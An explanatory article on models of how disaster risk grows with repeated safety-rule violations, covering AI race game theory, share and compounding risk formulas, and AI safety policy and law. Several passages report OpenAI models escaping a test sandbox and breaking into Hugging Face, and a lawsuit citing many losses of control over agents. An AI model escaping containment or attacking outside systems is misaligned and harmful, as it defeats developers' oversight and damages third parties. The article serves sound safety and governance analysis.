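# Modelling how the risk of disaster grows when safety rules are broken repeatedly

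## Why the number of violations matters, and what a model of it contains

Developers of a hazardous technology usually work under safety rules, such as tests they must run before a release. Following the rules takes time and money, so a developer with rivals has a reason to skip some of them. In a small family of mathematical models, the probability of a disaster depends on how often a developer broke the rules while building the product. Researchers built the best-known of these models to study competition in artificial intelligence (AI), but much of the arithmetic is the same as that used by engineers for machine parts and by hydrologists for floods.

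Suppose a developer skips a required test once, nothing happens, and it then skips the test ten more times. Estimates of how much danger has built up depend on how a model treats those skips. Each skip may be a separate gamble, as risky as the one before. Or the risk may depend on how careless the developer is in general, in which case eleven skips out of twelve tests are alarming but eleven out of a thousand are not. The timing of the skips may also matter, since an untested early prototype can do less harm than an untested finished system.

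### Where the idea came from

In *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (January 2019), Han, Pereira and Lenaerts proposed a programme of research on AI races. They thought it natural to assume that the probability of an AI disaster rises with the frequency of violations. In their model, set out in an appendix, a team that takes no precautions runs the maximum risk, p_r, and the risk falls linearly as the team breaks the rules less often. A team that follows the rules half the time therefore runs a risk of p_r/2, or 30% if the maximum is 60%.

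Few people would deny that more violations mean more danger. The claim that danger grows in exact proportion to their number is much stronger, and the appendix introduces it "for simplicity", without evidence from accidents.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), a preprint from later that year, kept the straight line and built a full race model around it. The journal version, published in 2020, replaced "the race for AI supremacy" in the title with "idealised AI race". Its abstract says that the race may not be real, but that belief in a race can have real consequences.

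Both versions say they use a model because data on such a race were not easily accessible. The preprint also cites the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology's effects are hard to predict until it is well developed and widely used, by which time they are already occurring. Nobody could estimate p_r from past cases, because the disaster had not happened.

Han and colleagues chose the model's inputs rather than measuring them. For the maximum risk, they tried values across the whole range from 0 to 1 and recorded which behaviour spread at each. They also chose the payoffs, for example a final prize of 10,000 units against a market worth 4 units per round. Their "early" and "late" races differ in the number of rounds, and a round has no fixed length in months. The results are therefore conditional. They show that unsafe development wins out if violators move faster by a certain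 amount and the maximum risk is at a certain level. Readers can use them to compare assumptions, but not to forecast when a disaster will happen or how likely one is.

### Rounds, shares and chances that accumulate

A round is one step of development in which a developer either follows or breaks the safety rules. If a developer issues a release every month and must test each one, a year has twelve rounds. A violation is a round in which the developer skips a required safety step or cuts it short. The violation share is the number of violations divided by the number of rounds, so three untested releases in the year give a share of 25%.

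In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play companies in a race, choosing Safe or Unsafe development in each round. Each player's risk was the maximum risk multiplied by their violation share, the fraction of rounds in which they chose Unsafe. With a maximum risk of 60%, a player who chose Unsafe in three of nine rounds ended with a risk of 20%.

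People often confuse the chance of an event on one occasion with its chance over many occasions. The "100-year flood" is the standard example. Holmes and Dinicola (2010) explain in *100-Year flood*, written for the US Geological Survey, that a flood of this size has a 1 in 100 chance of happening in any one year. According to Iowa Homeland Security's *understand flood risk*, a house in a recognised flood zone has a 26% chance of flooding over the 30 years of a mortgage. The chance of one year without a flood is 0.99, so the chance of thirty such years in a row is 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74, which leaves a 0.26 chance of at least one flood. Adding 1% thirty times would give 30%, which is too high because it counts a house that floods twice as two flooded houses.

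Multiplying in this way requires the occasions to be independent, meaning that what happens on one does not change the chances on another. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards agency, gives the example of a processing unit that works only if both of its identical microprocessors work. If the chips fail independently, the unit's chance of survival is one chip's chance squared. Safety violations may well not be independent. If the skipped test checks for one particular flaw and the product hardly changes between releases, the flaw is either there or not, and the eleventh skip adds little to the danger of the first.

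A yearly chance is a coarse measure when danger changes from day to day. A finer measure is the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes at a given moment if it has not struck yet. NIST compares it to a car's speedometer, which shows the speed at this instant and may show a different one at the next. Cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard added up over time, as distance is speed added up over time. IEEE's *Hazard Function* gives the chance of surviving the whole period as e^(-H), where e is about 2.718. With a steady hazard of 0.01 per month, H is 0.3 after thirty months, so the chance of survival is 74% and the chance of disaster is 26%.

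The hazard can change over time. One of the handbook's examples is a fuel pump that wears out with use. About 30% of these pumps fail within five years of ordinary driving. By the same formula, about 12% fail in the first half of that time and 18% in the second. A developer whose systems grow more powerful every year might also face a rising hazard. NIST restricts the term to things that fail once and stay failed, so it fits a disaster that ends the race better than a setback from which the developer recovers.

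### Payoffs, best replies and equilibrium

The remaining terms come from game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A payoff is what a player gets from an outcome. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, the payoffs in each round were as follows.

| Own choice | Payoff if the rival plays Safe | Payoff if the rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
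| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A best reply is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff against a given choice by the rival. Here, Unsafe is the best reply in both columns, since 2.4 is more than 1 and 2 is more than 0.6. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each player's choice is a best reply to the other's, so neither gains by changing alone. In this one-round game, the only equilibrium is for both to play Unsafe.

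The table leaves out the risk of a setback, which applied at the end of the race. An Unsafe round moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1, and the player who had advanced furthest won a prize of 100, or 50 after a tie. A player who won or tied then faced the accumulated risk, and a setback wiped out that player's earnings.

A worked example shows how much the risk formula can matter. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the average in the experiment, with a maximum risk of 90% and a rival who always plays Safe. A player who also always plays Safe earns 59, with 9 from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize. Playing Unsafe every round would earn 121.6, but the player has only a 10% chance of keeping it, so the average is about 12. The best reply to this rival is to play Unsafe exactly once, which earns about 99 on average. One violation wins the entire prize by half a step, at one ninth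 of the maximum risk, or 10%. These figures would change if the rival retaliated or if the formula put more of the danger on the first violation.

### The choices in every such model

Anyone who builds such a model has to decide what to count, how to turn the count into a probability, who suffers from the disaster, when the model randomly determines whether it happens, and whether developers react to the risk.

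Counting violations is only one way to model the risk. Han and colleagues gave developers two moves per round, safe or unsafe, so a slightly shortened test and a missing one would count the same. In a follow-up by the same group, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), the risk depends only on the omissions of the winning team or teams. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and the model does not count violations. The firms are racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle a broad range of intellectual tasks. More safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. This approach suits a firm that underfunds its safety team without breaking any particular rule.

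The straight line from 2019 is one way to turn a count of violations into a probability of disaster. Other formulas give each violation its own chance of disaster or let danger build up over time. The straight line has influenced the published results less than its fame suggests. The two-player model in the preprint has three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying the rival's last move. The violation share is zero for an always-safe developer and one for an always-unsafe developer. Only a conditionally safe developer facing an unsafe rival has a share in between, but that developer loses the race and its payoff includes no disaster risk. The payoffs therefore contain either no risk or the full p_r, and any curve with the same two end points would have produced the same results. In the 2026 experiment, people mixed safe and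 unsafe rounds as they liked, so the shape of the line did affect what they stood to lose.

The early models treated the disaster as a private risk, meaning that it harms only the violator. Han and colleagues defended this in their research agenda by contrasting an AI race with climate change, where everyone shares the damage. In an AI race, they argued, the team that neglects safety is the one whose product is likely to fail. This is plausible for a botched product launch but much less so for a system that brings down a power grid. A supplement to the preprint therefore lets the disaster also take away some fraction of a safe rival's payoff, from none to all of it. Fernández Domingos and Han kept the risk private to isolate individual incentives, and they list this as a limitation of their study because many real safety failures harm other people.

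The timing of a possible disaster affects what a developer who skipped a test can conclude from seeing nothing happen. In the 2019 agenda, a disaster can occur only once development is complete, although a footnote allows for smaller disasters earlier. Under the main assumption, quiet months after a violation offer no reassurance, because nothing could have gone wrong yet. If the model instead checks for disaster separately in each round, each quiet round is at least weak evidence that the risk per violation is low. The preprint is ambiguous about timing. Its text describes the setback as happening during the race, but its payoff formula applies the risk once, to everything the developer earned.

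The last modelling choice is whether developers respond to the danger. Unlike pumps or other equipment, developers may know the risk of failure, or think they do, and act on it. Han and colleagues point out that a team which underestimates the risk will break the rules more often. A model that includes these reactions must therefore represent both the actual risk and what developers believe it to be. Reactions can also reverse the effect of a change that looks helpful or harmful. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom once AGI arrives depends on the size of the market. Above a critical size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

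## Deciding what counts as a round and as a violation

In the race experiments, every player chose between Safe and Unsafe a known number of times, so counting violations was easy. A real AI developer's year isn't divided into rounds. Anyone calculating its violation share has to decide what one round is, and that choice alone can triple the estimated risk. They also have to decide which lapses count as violations and how much weight to give each one.

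### Choosing the round

Suppose a developer carries out two training runs (the long computations that produce a new model) in a year and releases eight versions from them. It must test each version before release. It skips the test three times, twice in March and once in April, and all three untested versions come from the first training run. In the table below, a round counts as a violation if the developer skipped at least one test in it. The last column multiplies the share of rounds that count as violations by a maximum risk of 60%, as in the formula of Han and colleagues.

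| What counts as a round | Rounds | Violations | Violation share | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | 2 | 1 | 50% | 30% |
| Release | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 22.5% |
| Month | 12 | 2 | 17% | 10% |

The developer's conduct is the same in every row. Using months as rounds gives the lowest figure, partly because a month with no release counts as a safe round even though there was no test to skip.

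Counting each release as a round has a different weakness, because it leaves out unreleased models. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an isolated environment in July 2026 when they escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a repository for open-source AI tools. At least one of those models had not been released. Counting training runs would include it, but would lump months of testing and internal use into one round.

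A better unit is an occasion when the developer has a duty to meet, because a developer can only break a rule that applies at the time. Statisticians call these occasions units of exposure. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and review its safety framework every year (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A developer with eight such releases a year would have thirteen scheduled duties: eight reports, four summaries and one review. If it missed one summary, its violation share would be about 8% across all duties but 25% for the quarterly ones. Counting each type of duty separately keeps a good record on frequent, easy duties from hiding failures in rarer ones.

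Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must judge whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable before deciding to develop, release or use it (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Counting each of these decisions as a round gives at least three rounds per model, some of them well before the public sees it.

### Kinds of violation

The clearest violation is leaving out a required step, but people may disagree about whether the rule required it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's safety policy, bars it from releasing a model rated "high" risk without safeguards in place, as Fortune (2026) reported. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with that rating for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.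 SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so such an omission could also break state law.

OpenAI disputed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said the framework required the extra safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that its tests had found no such autonomy. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and acknowledged that it had no definitive test of autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation. A careful modeller would mark this release as disputed and run the calculation both with and without counting it as a violation.

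Late tests and poor tests are harder to fit into a yes-or-no record. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed both in October 2024 after reviewing its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had finished one set of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and said the extra time had improved them. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In general, though, a poor test can be worse than a late one, because it may understate a model's abilities and make the model look safe when it is not, rather than just delay the result.

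Failing to report an incident is a violation only if the developer was required to report it. KQED found that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, even though it seems an obvious case for reporting. Most incidents that developers must report under the law involve death, injury or a catastrophe (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage). Developers must also report some cases in which a model deceives them, but not when this happens during tests designed to provoke deception.

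Incidents need their own column, because they can happen with or without a violation. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor its testing. The complaint cites more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI, by its own account, lost control of AI agents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. It also alleges that about 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. One missing control could have led to many of these incidents, so the figure of 80 is not a direct count of violations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

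### When the rule itself changes

A developer can also avoid a violation by rewriting a rule before it applies. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time it had a model that needed the third. It released such a model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company had not kept the promise. Anthropic answered that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy, and later added that the current policy defined the capabilities that would require ASL-4. Obsolete countered that the policy still lacked the detailed warning-sign tests Anthropic had originally promised.

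Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when its new policy dropped a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. That commitment had implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not provide the safeguards. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It kept its existing safeguards and added public risk reports every three to six months.

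In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They still prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They also note that the old promise was weaker than many thought, because an escape clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

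The most awkward detail for a modeller is the old policy's threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Once a model crossed it, the company had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but that ruling this out was becoming harder. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Two weeks later, the new policy removed both the threshold and the binding requirement.

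Suppose a later model crosses the old threshold and Anthropic releases it without the written case. The release would violate the 2025 rules but not the current ones, though the danger from the missing analysis is the same either way. A modeller should therefore keep two tallies, one against the current rules and one against the rules as they stood on a fixed date. The older rules are not always better, however. After its late tests in 2024, Anthropic lengthened the testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work, so a tally against the earlier rules would count a careful test in the fifth month as late.

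The rules can also change under the law, because SB 53 lets developers revise their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Anthropic keeps the framework it uses to comply with SB 53 separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaking the voluntary policy does not necessarily break the law. Changing rules also complicate comparisons between companies. KQED cites a Future of Life Institute finding that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

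### Weighting violations by severity

The race models weight all violations equally, which assumes that each is equally dangerous. California law has examples of both equal and graded penalties. Under SB 53, the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. In its suit against OpenAI under unfair competition and public nuisance law, the state seeks a flat $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves.

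To weight violations, a modeller scores each round from 0 for full compliance to 1 for the worst kind of lapse, then averages the scores to get the weighted share of violations. If a round contains several lapses, the simplest approach is to score only the most serious one, which keeps the weighted share from exceeding 100%.

The weights given to different violations can change which developer looks riskier. For example, two developers might each have twenty rounds, in which one runs five tests a few days late and the other skips one test. With equal weights, their violation shares are 25% and 5%, so the first looks five times as risky. If a late test has a weight of 0.1 and a skipped test a weight of 1, the shares become 2.5% and 5%. The first developer is safer only if a late test is less than a fifth as dangerous as a skipped one.

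Ideally, a violation's weight would reflect how much the omitted step would have reduced the chance of disaster. Nobody has good measurements of this for AI developers, so it is more honest to try several sets of weights and see which conclusions hold across them than to rely on one. Missing reports need particular care because failing to send one may cause little danger directly but can hide more serious lapses.

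### Who could keep the record

Developers know more than anyone else about their own lapses but often have little reason to publish them. SB 53 lets staff who work on the risk of critical incidents report violations to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, but the law exempts these from public records requests. From January 2027 the office must publish annual summaries with the incidents combined and anonymised, so outsiders will not be able to calculate any one company's record from them.

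In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR staff do not have access to customer data or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers need the company's approval to publish.

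OpenAI announced its own programme in November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may disclose any refusal to confirm.

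Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI said that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR had proposed.

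Most of this work concerns how models behave and whether safeguards would catch them. Apollo, for example, will examine whether training encouraged models to undermine their developers. It could uncover violations, but nobody has asked it to check whether every required test was done on time. Anthropic's 2026 policy includes something closer to such a check. Williams and Freund report that a third party reviews each year whether the company has met its main procedural commitments.

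### An invented log, and the violations missing from it

No public record lists every round and violation for a real AI developer, so the log below is invented. It covers three developers over twenty rounds. In each round, a developer builds a new version of its system and must test it before anyone inside or outside the company uses it. Every violation in the log is a test skipped entirely and has a weight of 1. None of the developers has had a disaster by the end of round 20.

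| Developer | Rounds with a skipped test | Violations | Violation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 and 14 | 2 | 10% |
| B | 13 to 20 | 8 | 40% |
| C | 1 to 16 | 16 | 80% |

B complied for twelve rounds and then stopped testing. C skipped its first sixteen tests and then began to comply. C has twice as many violations, but all of B's are in the later rounds, when its systems may be more powerful.

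The log shows what really happened, which an outside observer would rarely know. Suppose B is open with inspectors, who find 75% of its violations, while C is secretive and inspectors find only 25%. On average they will record six violations for B and four for C, so C will look safer even though it committed twice as many. KQED made a similar point about real companies in July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were then the only leading developers to have publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment, but others may have had escapes they didn't disclose.

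If inspectors know their detection rate, they can correct the recorded number of violations by dividing it by that rate. C's four recorded violations divided by 0.25 give the true sixteen. If they don't know the rate, they can estimate it by having two reviewers search independently. Suppose one reviewer finds eight of C's violations and the other finds six, with three on both lists. The first reviewer found half of the second's six, so eight is probably about half of the total, which again gives sixteen. This method fails if the developer withholds the same material from both reviewers, because neither can find the violations in it.

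## Choosing the formula that turns violations into a probability

A count of violations, even a complete one, is not yet a probability of disaster. Two simple formulas can turn it into one. The share rule is the straight line that Han and colleagues used:

disaster probability = p_r × (violations ÷ rounds)

In the compounding rule, every violation carries its own independent chance of disaster, q, and the chances build up over n violations as the yearly chance of a flood does over a mortgage:

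disaster probability = 1 − (1 − q)^n

The share rule and the compounding rule give different results mainly because only the share rule includes the number of rounds.

Published models sometimes blur the difference between a count and a share. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* describes the risk as rising with the number of times the winner omitted safety requirements, which suggests a count. But the developers in that model either always follow the rules or never do, so a count and a share can't be told apart.

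### What each formula assumes about the world

Suppose a developer builds a product with ten parts, one in each round, and skips the tests on five of them. After launch, a single severe strain falls on one part at random. If untested parts fail under such a strain 60% of the time and tested parts never do, the chance of disaster is half of 60%, or 30%, and the share rule is exactly right. If the strain instead falls on all ten parts and each untested part fails independently, the compounding rule is right, and each extra untested part adds to the danger however many tested parts there are.

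The share rule also suits a danger that depends on a developer's general habits. An inspector who finds that a firm skipped 40% of its tests may take this as a sign of how the firm handles everything else, including hazards that no rule covers. In that case, a 40% share indicates about the same danger whether the firm skipped those tests over 20 rounds or 200.

The risk never exceeds p_r under the share rule, but it approaches certainty under the compounding rule as violations accumulate. A ceiling makes sense if the technology may be harmless however carelessly people build it. A modeller who believes this can keep the compounding rule and multiply the result by the probability that the technology is dangerous at all.

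### The two rules side by side

To make the comparison fair, the table below sets both formulas to 60% for ten violations in ten rounds, which makes q about 8.8%.

| Violations | Rounds | Share rule | Compounding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6% | 9% |
| 5 | 10 | 30% | 37% |
| 10 | 10 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 5 | 60% | 37% |
| 10 | 20 | 30% | 60% |
| 20 | 20 | 60% | 84% |

Over ten rounds, the compounding rule gives a higher probability than the share rule for one to nine violations, and the two are equal at ten. The share rule adds 6 percentage points for every violation. The compounding rule adds 8.8 points for the first and only 3.8 for the tenth, because the tenth can cause the disaster only if the first nine did not. The flattening curve can be misleading, because a developer that has survived nine violations still runs an 8.8% risk with the next one.

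The gap between the two rules within a fixed number of rounds also depends on the maximum risk. Fernández Domingos and Han used maximums of 10%, 60% and 90% in their experiment. For a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds, the share rule gives risks of 5%, 30% and 45%, while the compounding rule, set to the same maximums, would give 5.1%, 37% and 68%. When the total risk is small, two violations rarely both lead to disaster, so adding the chances gives nearly the same answer as compounding them. The choice of formula could therefore have mattered much more in the 90% version of the experiment than in the 10% version.

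The last three rows of the table show that the formulas differ more when the number of rounds changes. Under the share rule, a developer that breaks the rules in all of its first twenty rounds has a 60% probability of disaster, the same as after ten.

### Whether later safe rounds reduce the risk

Suppose a developer breaks the rules in its first five rounds and follows them in the next five. The share rule gives 60% after round five and 30% after round ten, because violations then make up half the record instead of all of it. The compounding figure is 37% at both points.

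Players in the experiment could see this dilution as they played. The instructions said that the risk would be calculated at the end of the game, but the screen showed each player's current risk in every round. With a maximum of 60%, the formula gives a player who opens with Unsafe and then plays Safe a risk of 60% after one round, 30% after two and 20% after three. A player who has chosen Unsafe every time is already at the maximum, so another Unsafe round adds no risk, while a Safe round reduces it.

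Dilution makes sense if later work repairs earlier faults and no disaster can happen before the repair. For example, a developer that skipped a test in March may run it in June, find the flaw and fix it before launch. Dilution also makes sense if the developer throws away its early, untested versions and builds the final product from tested ones.

It makes much less sense if the danger was present at the time of the violation. An untested system that ran for five months could have done harm throughout that time, and good conduct afterwards cannot change that. Later tests could not have undone the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, and they cannot help if someone has already copied a dangerous model. Even where repair is possible, a safe round helps only if the developer uses it to look for old faults. Under the share rule, however, a routine update that passes its own test dilutes the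 record of violations just as much as a thorough search for earlier mistakes.

A modeller who thinks faults get repaired during safe rounds can include this in the compounding rule directly. Suppose a disaster can happen only at launch, and each safe round gives a 20% chance of finding and fixing any given fault left by an earlier violation. After five safe rounds, a fault has a 33% chance of remaining (0.8⁵). Each of the five violations then carries a risk of about 2.9% instead of 8.8%, and the total risk falls from 37% to about 14%. That is well below the share rule's 30%, so dilution can understate the benefit of good repairs, as well as show a benefit when no repairs were made. The advantage of the longer calculation is that someone could check the 20% against the developer's work.

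### Speed and the length of the race

In the model by Han and colleagues, a safe developer needs W rounds to finish, while one that always breaks the rules needs only W/s, where s is its speed advantage. If a safe developer needs fifteen rounds and s is 1.5, the violator finishes in ten.

Under the share rule, finishing early does not reduce the violator's risk. Its violation share is 100%, so its risk is p_r whether it takes ten rounds or fifteen. Under the compounding rule, finishing early lowers the risk because the violator is exposed fewer times. With q at 8.8%, ten violations carry a risk of 60%, compared with 75% for fifteen. If the violator were three times as fast as a safe developer, it would need five rounds and its risk would fall to 37%.

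It seems strange that breaking the rules should become safer the faster a violator works, and the result may be an artefact of counting risk by the round. A violator that finishes in ten rounds does the same amount of work as a safe developer does in fifteen, so it does 1.5 times as much work per round. If the danger comes from untested work, the modeller should count fifteen exposures, and working faster no longer lowers the risk. If it comes from time spent operating an unsafe system, ten is the better count. Anyone using the compounding rule therefore has to specify whether q is a chance per round, per step of work or per month. The experiment avoided this problem because both players always played the same number of rounds, and choosing Unsafe moved a player further in each one.

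The length of the race matters even more. Han and colleagues used the same range of values for p_r in a short race of 100 rounds and a long one of a million. Under the compounding rule, the two races are very unlikely to have the same risk. If s is 1.5 and each violation has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster, a developer that always breaks the rules runs a risk of about 0.07% in the short race and 99.9% in the long one.

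This affects their surprising conclusion that encouraging risk-taking in a long race can benefit society. With their payoffs and no monitoring, developers who all ignore the rules earn more on average than developers who all follow them, provided p_r is below 50%. In a million-round race with compounding risk, p_r stays below 50% only if q is less than about one in a million. The conclusion may still hold for nearly harmless violations, but a reader who sees only "p_r below 50%" could easily think it covers much more dangerous ones.

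### Adding risk to the safe rounds

Both formulas give a developer with no violations zero chance of disaster. In reality, following every safety rule doesn't remove all risk, because tests miss flaws and some hazards have no test.

To allow for this, a modeller can give safe rounds a smaller chance of disaster, q₀. The compounding rule becomes

1 − (1 − q₀)^(safe rounds) × (1 − q)^(violations)

With q₀ at 1% and q at 8.8%, ten safe rounds carry a risk of about 10%. Five violations and five safe rounds carry a risk of 40%, compared with 37% when safe rounds had no risk. Later safe rounds now raise the total slightly. The share rule needs a similar change, so that the risk equals that of a fully compliant developer plus the violation share multiplied by the difference between p_r and that risk. If the risk is 10% with full compliance and 60% with none, a violation share of 50% gives 35%.

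A baseline risk also makes speed matter again, because a developer who follows the rules takes longer and is exposed to that risk for more rounds. Suppose a job takes fifteen safe rounds at 1% each or ten unsafe rounds at 1.4% each. The total risk is about 14% for the safe route and 13% for the unsafe one. When the risks are small, breaking the rules lowers the total roughly when it raises the risk per round by a smaller factor than it raises speed. Defenders of a rule would therefore need to show that it prevents more danger than the delay adds. Without a baseline, following the rules is always safer in the model, even if the rules are pointless.

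### Curves and thresholds

Raising the violation share to a power before multiplying it by p_r turns the share rule's straight line into a curve with the same end points. With the share squared and p_r at 60%, a developer that breaks the rules half the time has a risk of 15% instead of 30%. This would suit a system with backups, in which a few lapses do little harm until they start to coincide. With the square root of the share, the risk is 42%. This would suit a system in which the first lapse does most of the damage, for example by letting an intruder in.

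The shape of the formula can affect whether a violation raises a player's expected earnings. In the nine-round example from the experiment, with a maximum risk of 90% and a rival who always plays Safe, a player who always plays Safe earns 59. A player who plays Unsafe once earns 110.4 before accounting for the risk. The next table shows average earnings after accounting for the risk under different formulas.

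| Formula | Risk after one violation in nine rounds | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Share squared | 1% | 109 |
| Share rule | 10% | 99 |
| Compounding rule | 23% | 85 |
| Square root of share | 30% | 77 |
| Full risk from the first violation | 90% | 11 |

Breaking the rules once is worthwhile unless it carries a risk of disaster above about 47%. Four of the five formulas give a risk well below that, so the incentive to break the rules once remains even if the shape of the curve is quite uncertain. It disappears only when the first violation accounts for most of the risk.

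The last row is a threshold rule, in which the risk jumps when violations pass a certain point. That point can come later than the first violation. For example, a modeller could set the risk at zero up to a violation share of 30% and at p_r above it. A developer that knew this would have no reason to avoid violations until it reached 30%, when it would have a strong reason to stop.

Experiments on climate cooperation have used thresholds for years. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) tested whether groups would contribute enough to reach a shared target. Players had to give up half their money on average to reach it, and if the group fell short, they faced a set probability of losing everything they had left. Half of the groups succeeded when that probability was high, but groups generally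 failed when it was 50% or lower. This is roughly how players would act if they wanted to maximise their average winnings, since giving up half of one's money to avoid a 50% chance of losing all of it gains nothing on average.

*Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?* (Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2016) analyses other curves. In its model, each player makes one contribution, and the total determines the chance that everyone loses what they kept. If contributions stand for safety work, this is a shared risk, unlike the private risk in the AI race experiment. When the risk falls in a straight line from certain loss at zero contributions to no risk at full contributions, a single player does best to give half. Two players settle on a third each, and five on a sixth, although a group of any size would do best if everyone gave half. Players in larger groups give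 less because each gives up all of what they contribute, while the effect of that contribution on the shared risk shrinks as the group grows.

They also bent the line by adding a power, λ. If x is the fraction of all the money that the group contributes, the risk is 1 − x^λ, and players in a group of d settle on giving λ/(λ + d) of their money. Five players each give a sixth when λ is 1 and half when λ is 5. But with λ at 5, a lot of safety work can reduce the risk very little, because the risk stays high until contributions are almost complete. Five players who each give half still face a 97% chance of losing the rest.

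How much players give depends on how steeply the risk falls at their current level of contributions, relative to the number of players. Hagel and colleagues tested this with an S-shaped curve, a smoothed version of a threshold. For five players, doubling the steepness raised the contribution they settled on from 44% to 63% of their money, close to the 64% that was best for the group. A perfectly sharp threshold can keep a group of any size at the target if the loss is likely enough, because each player can see that giving slightly less would bring on the full risk.

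*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports experiments in which fear of crossing a known threshold made players almost certain to cooperate, even when they were unsure how bad the consequences would be. Cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold was. AI developers face this second kind of uncertainty, since nobody knows how many skipped tests are too many. A formula that assumes a known threshold is therefore a poor basis for predicting that developers will restrain themselves.

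The shape of the risk curve sometimes matters less. *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*, a modelling study, varied the curve because climate scientists disagree about where thresholds lie and how steep they are. When a disaster would destroy most of their wealth, players in the study's two-round game gave about half their money if the risk fell in a straight line, and only slightly more if there was a threshold.

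The practical response is to try several shapes of risk function. Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2012), in *Risk-driven migration and the collective-risk social dilemma*, used a function with a single adjustable number that changes its shape from a sharp step to a flat line. A model of safety violations could do the same, and a result that holds across most of the range would deserve more trust than one that holds only when the line is perfectly straight.

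### Applying the rules to the three-developer log

The invented log has 26 violations over twenty rounds: two by A, eight by B and sixteen by C. The table shows the results of the compounding rule for three values of q. Its last column shows the results of the share rule, with p_r set to 18.2%, the compounding figure for twenty violations at q = 1%.

| Developer | Compounding, q = 0.1% | Compounding, q = 1% | Compounding, q = 5% | Share rule, p_r = 18.2% |
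|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| B | 0.8% | 8% | 34% | 7% |
| C | 1.6% | 15% | 56% | 15% |
| At least one disaster | 2.6% | 23% | 74% | 22% |

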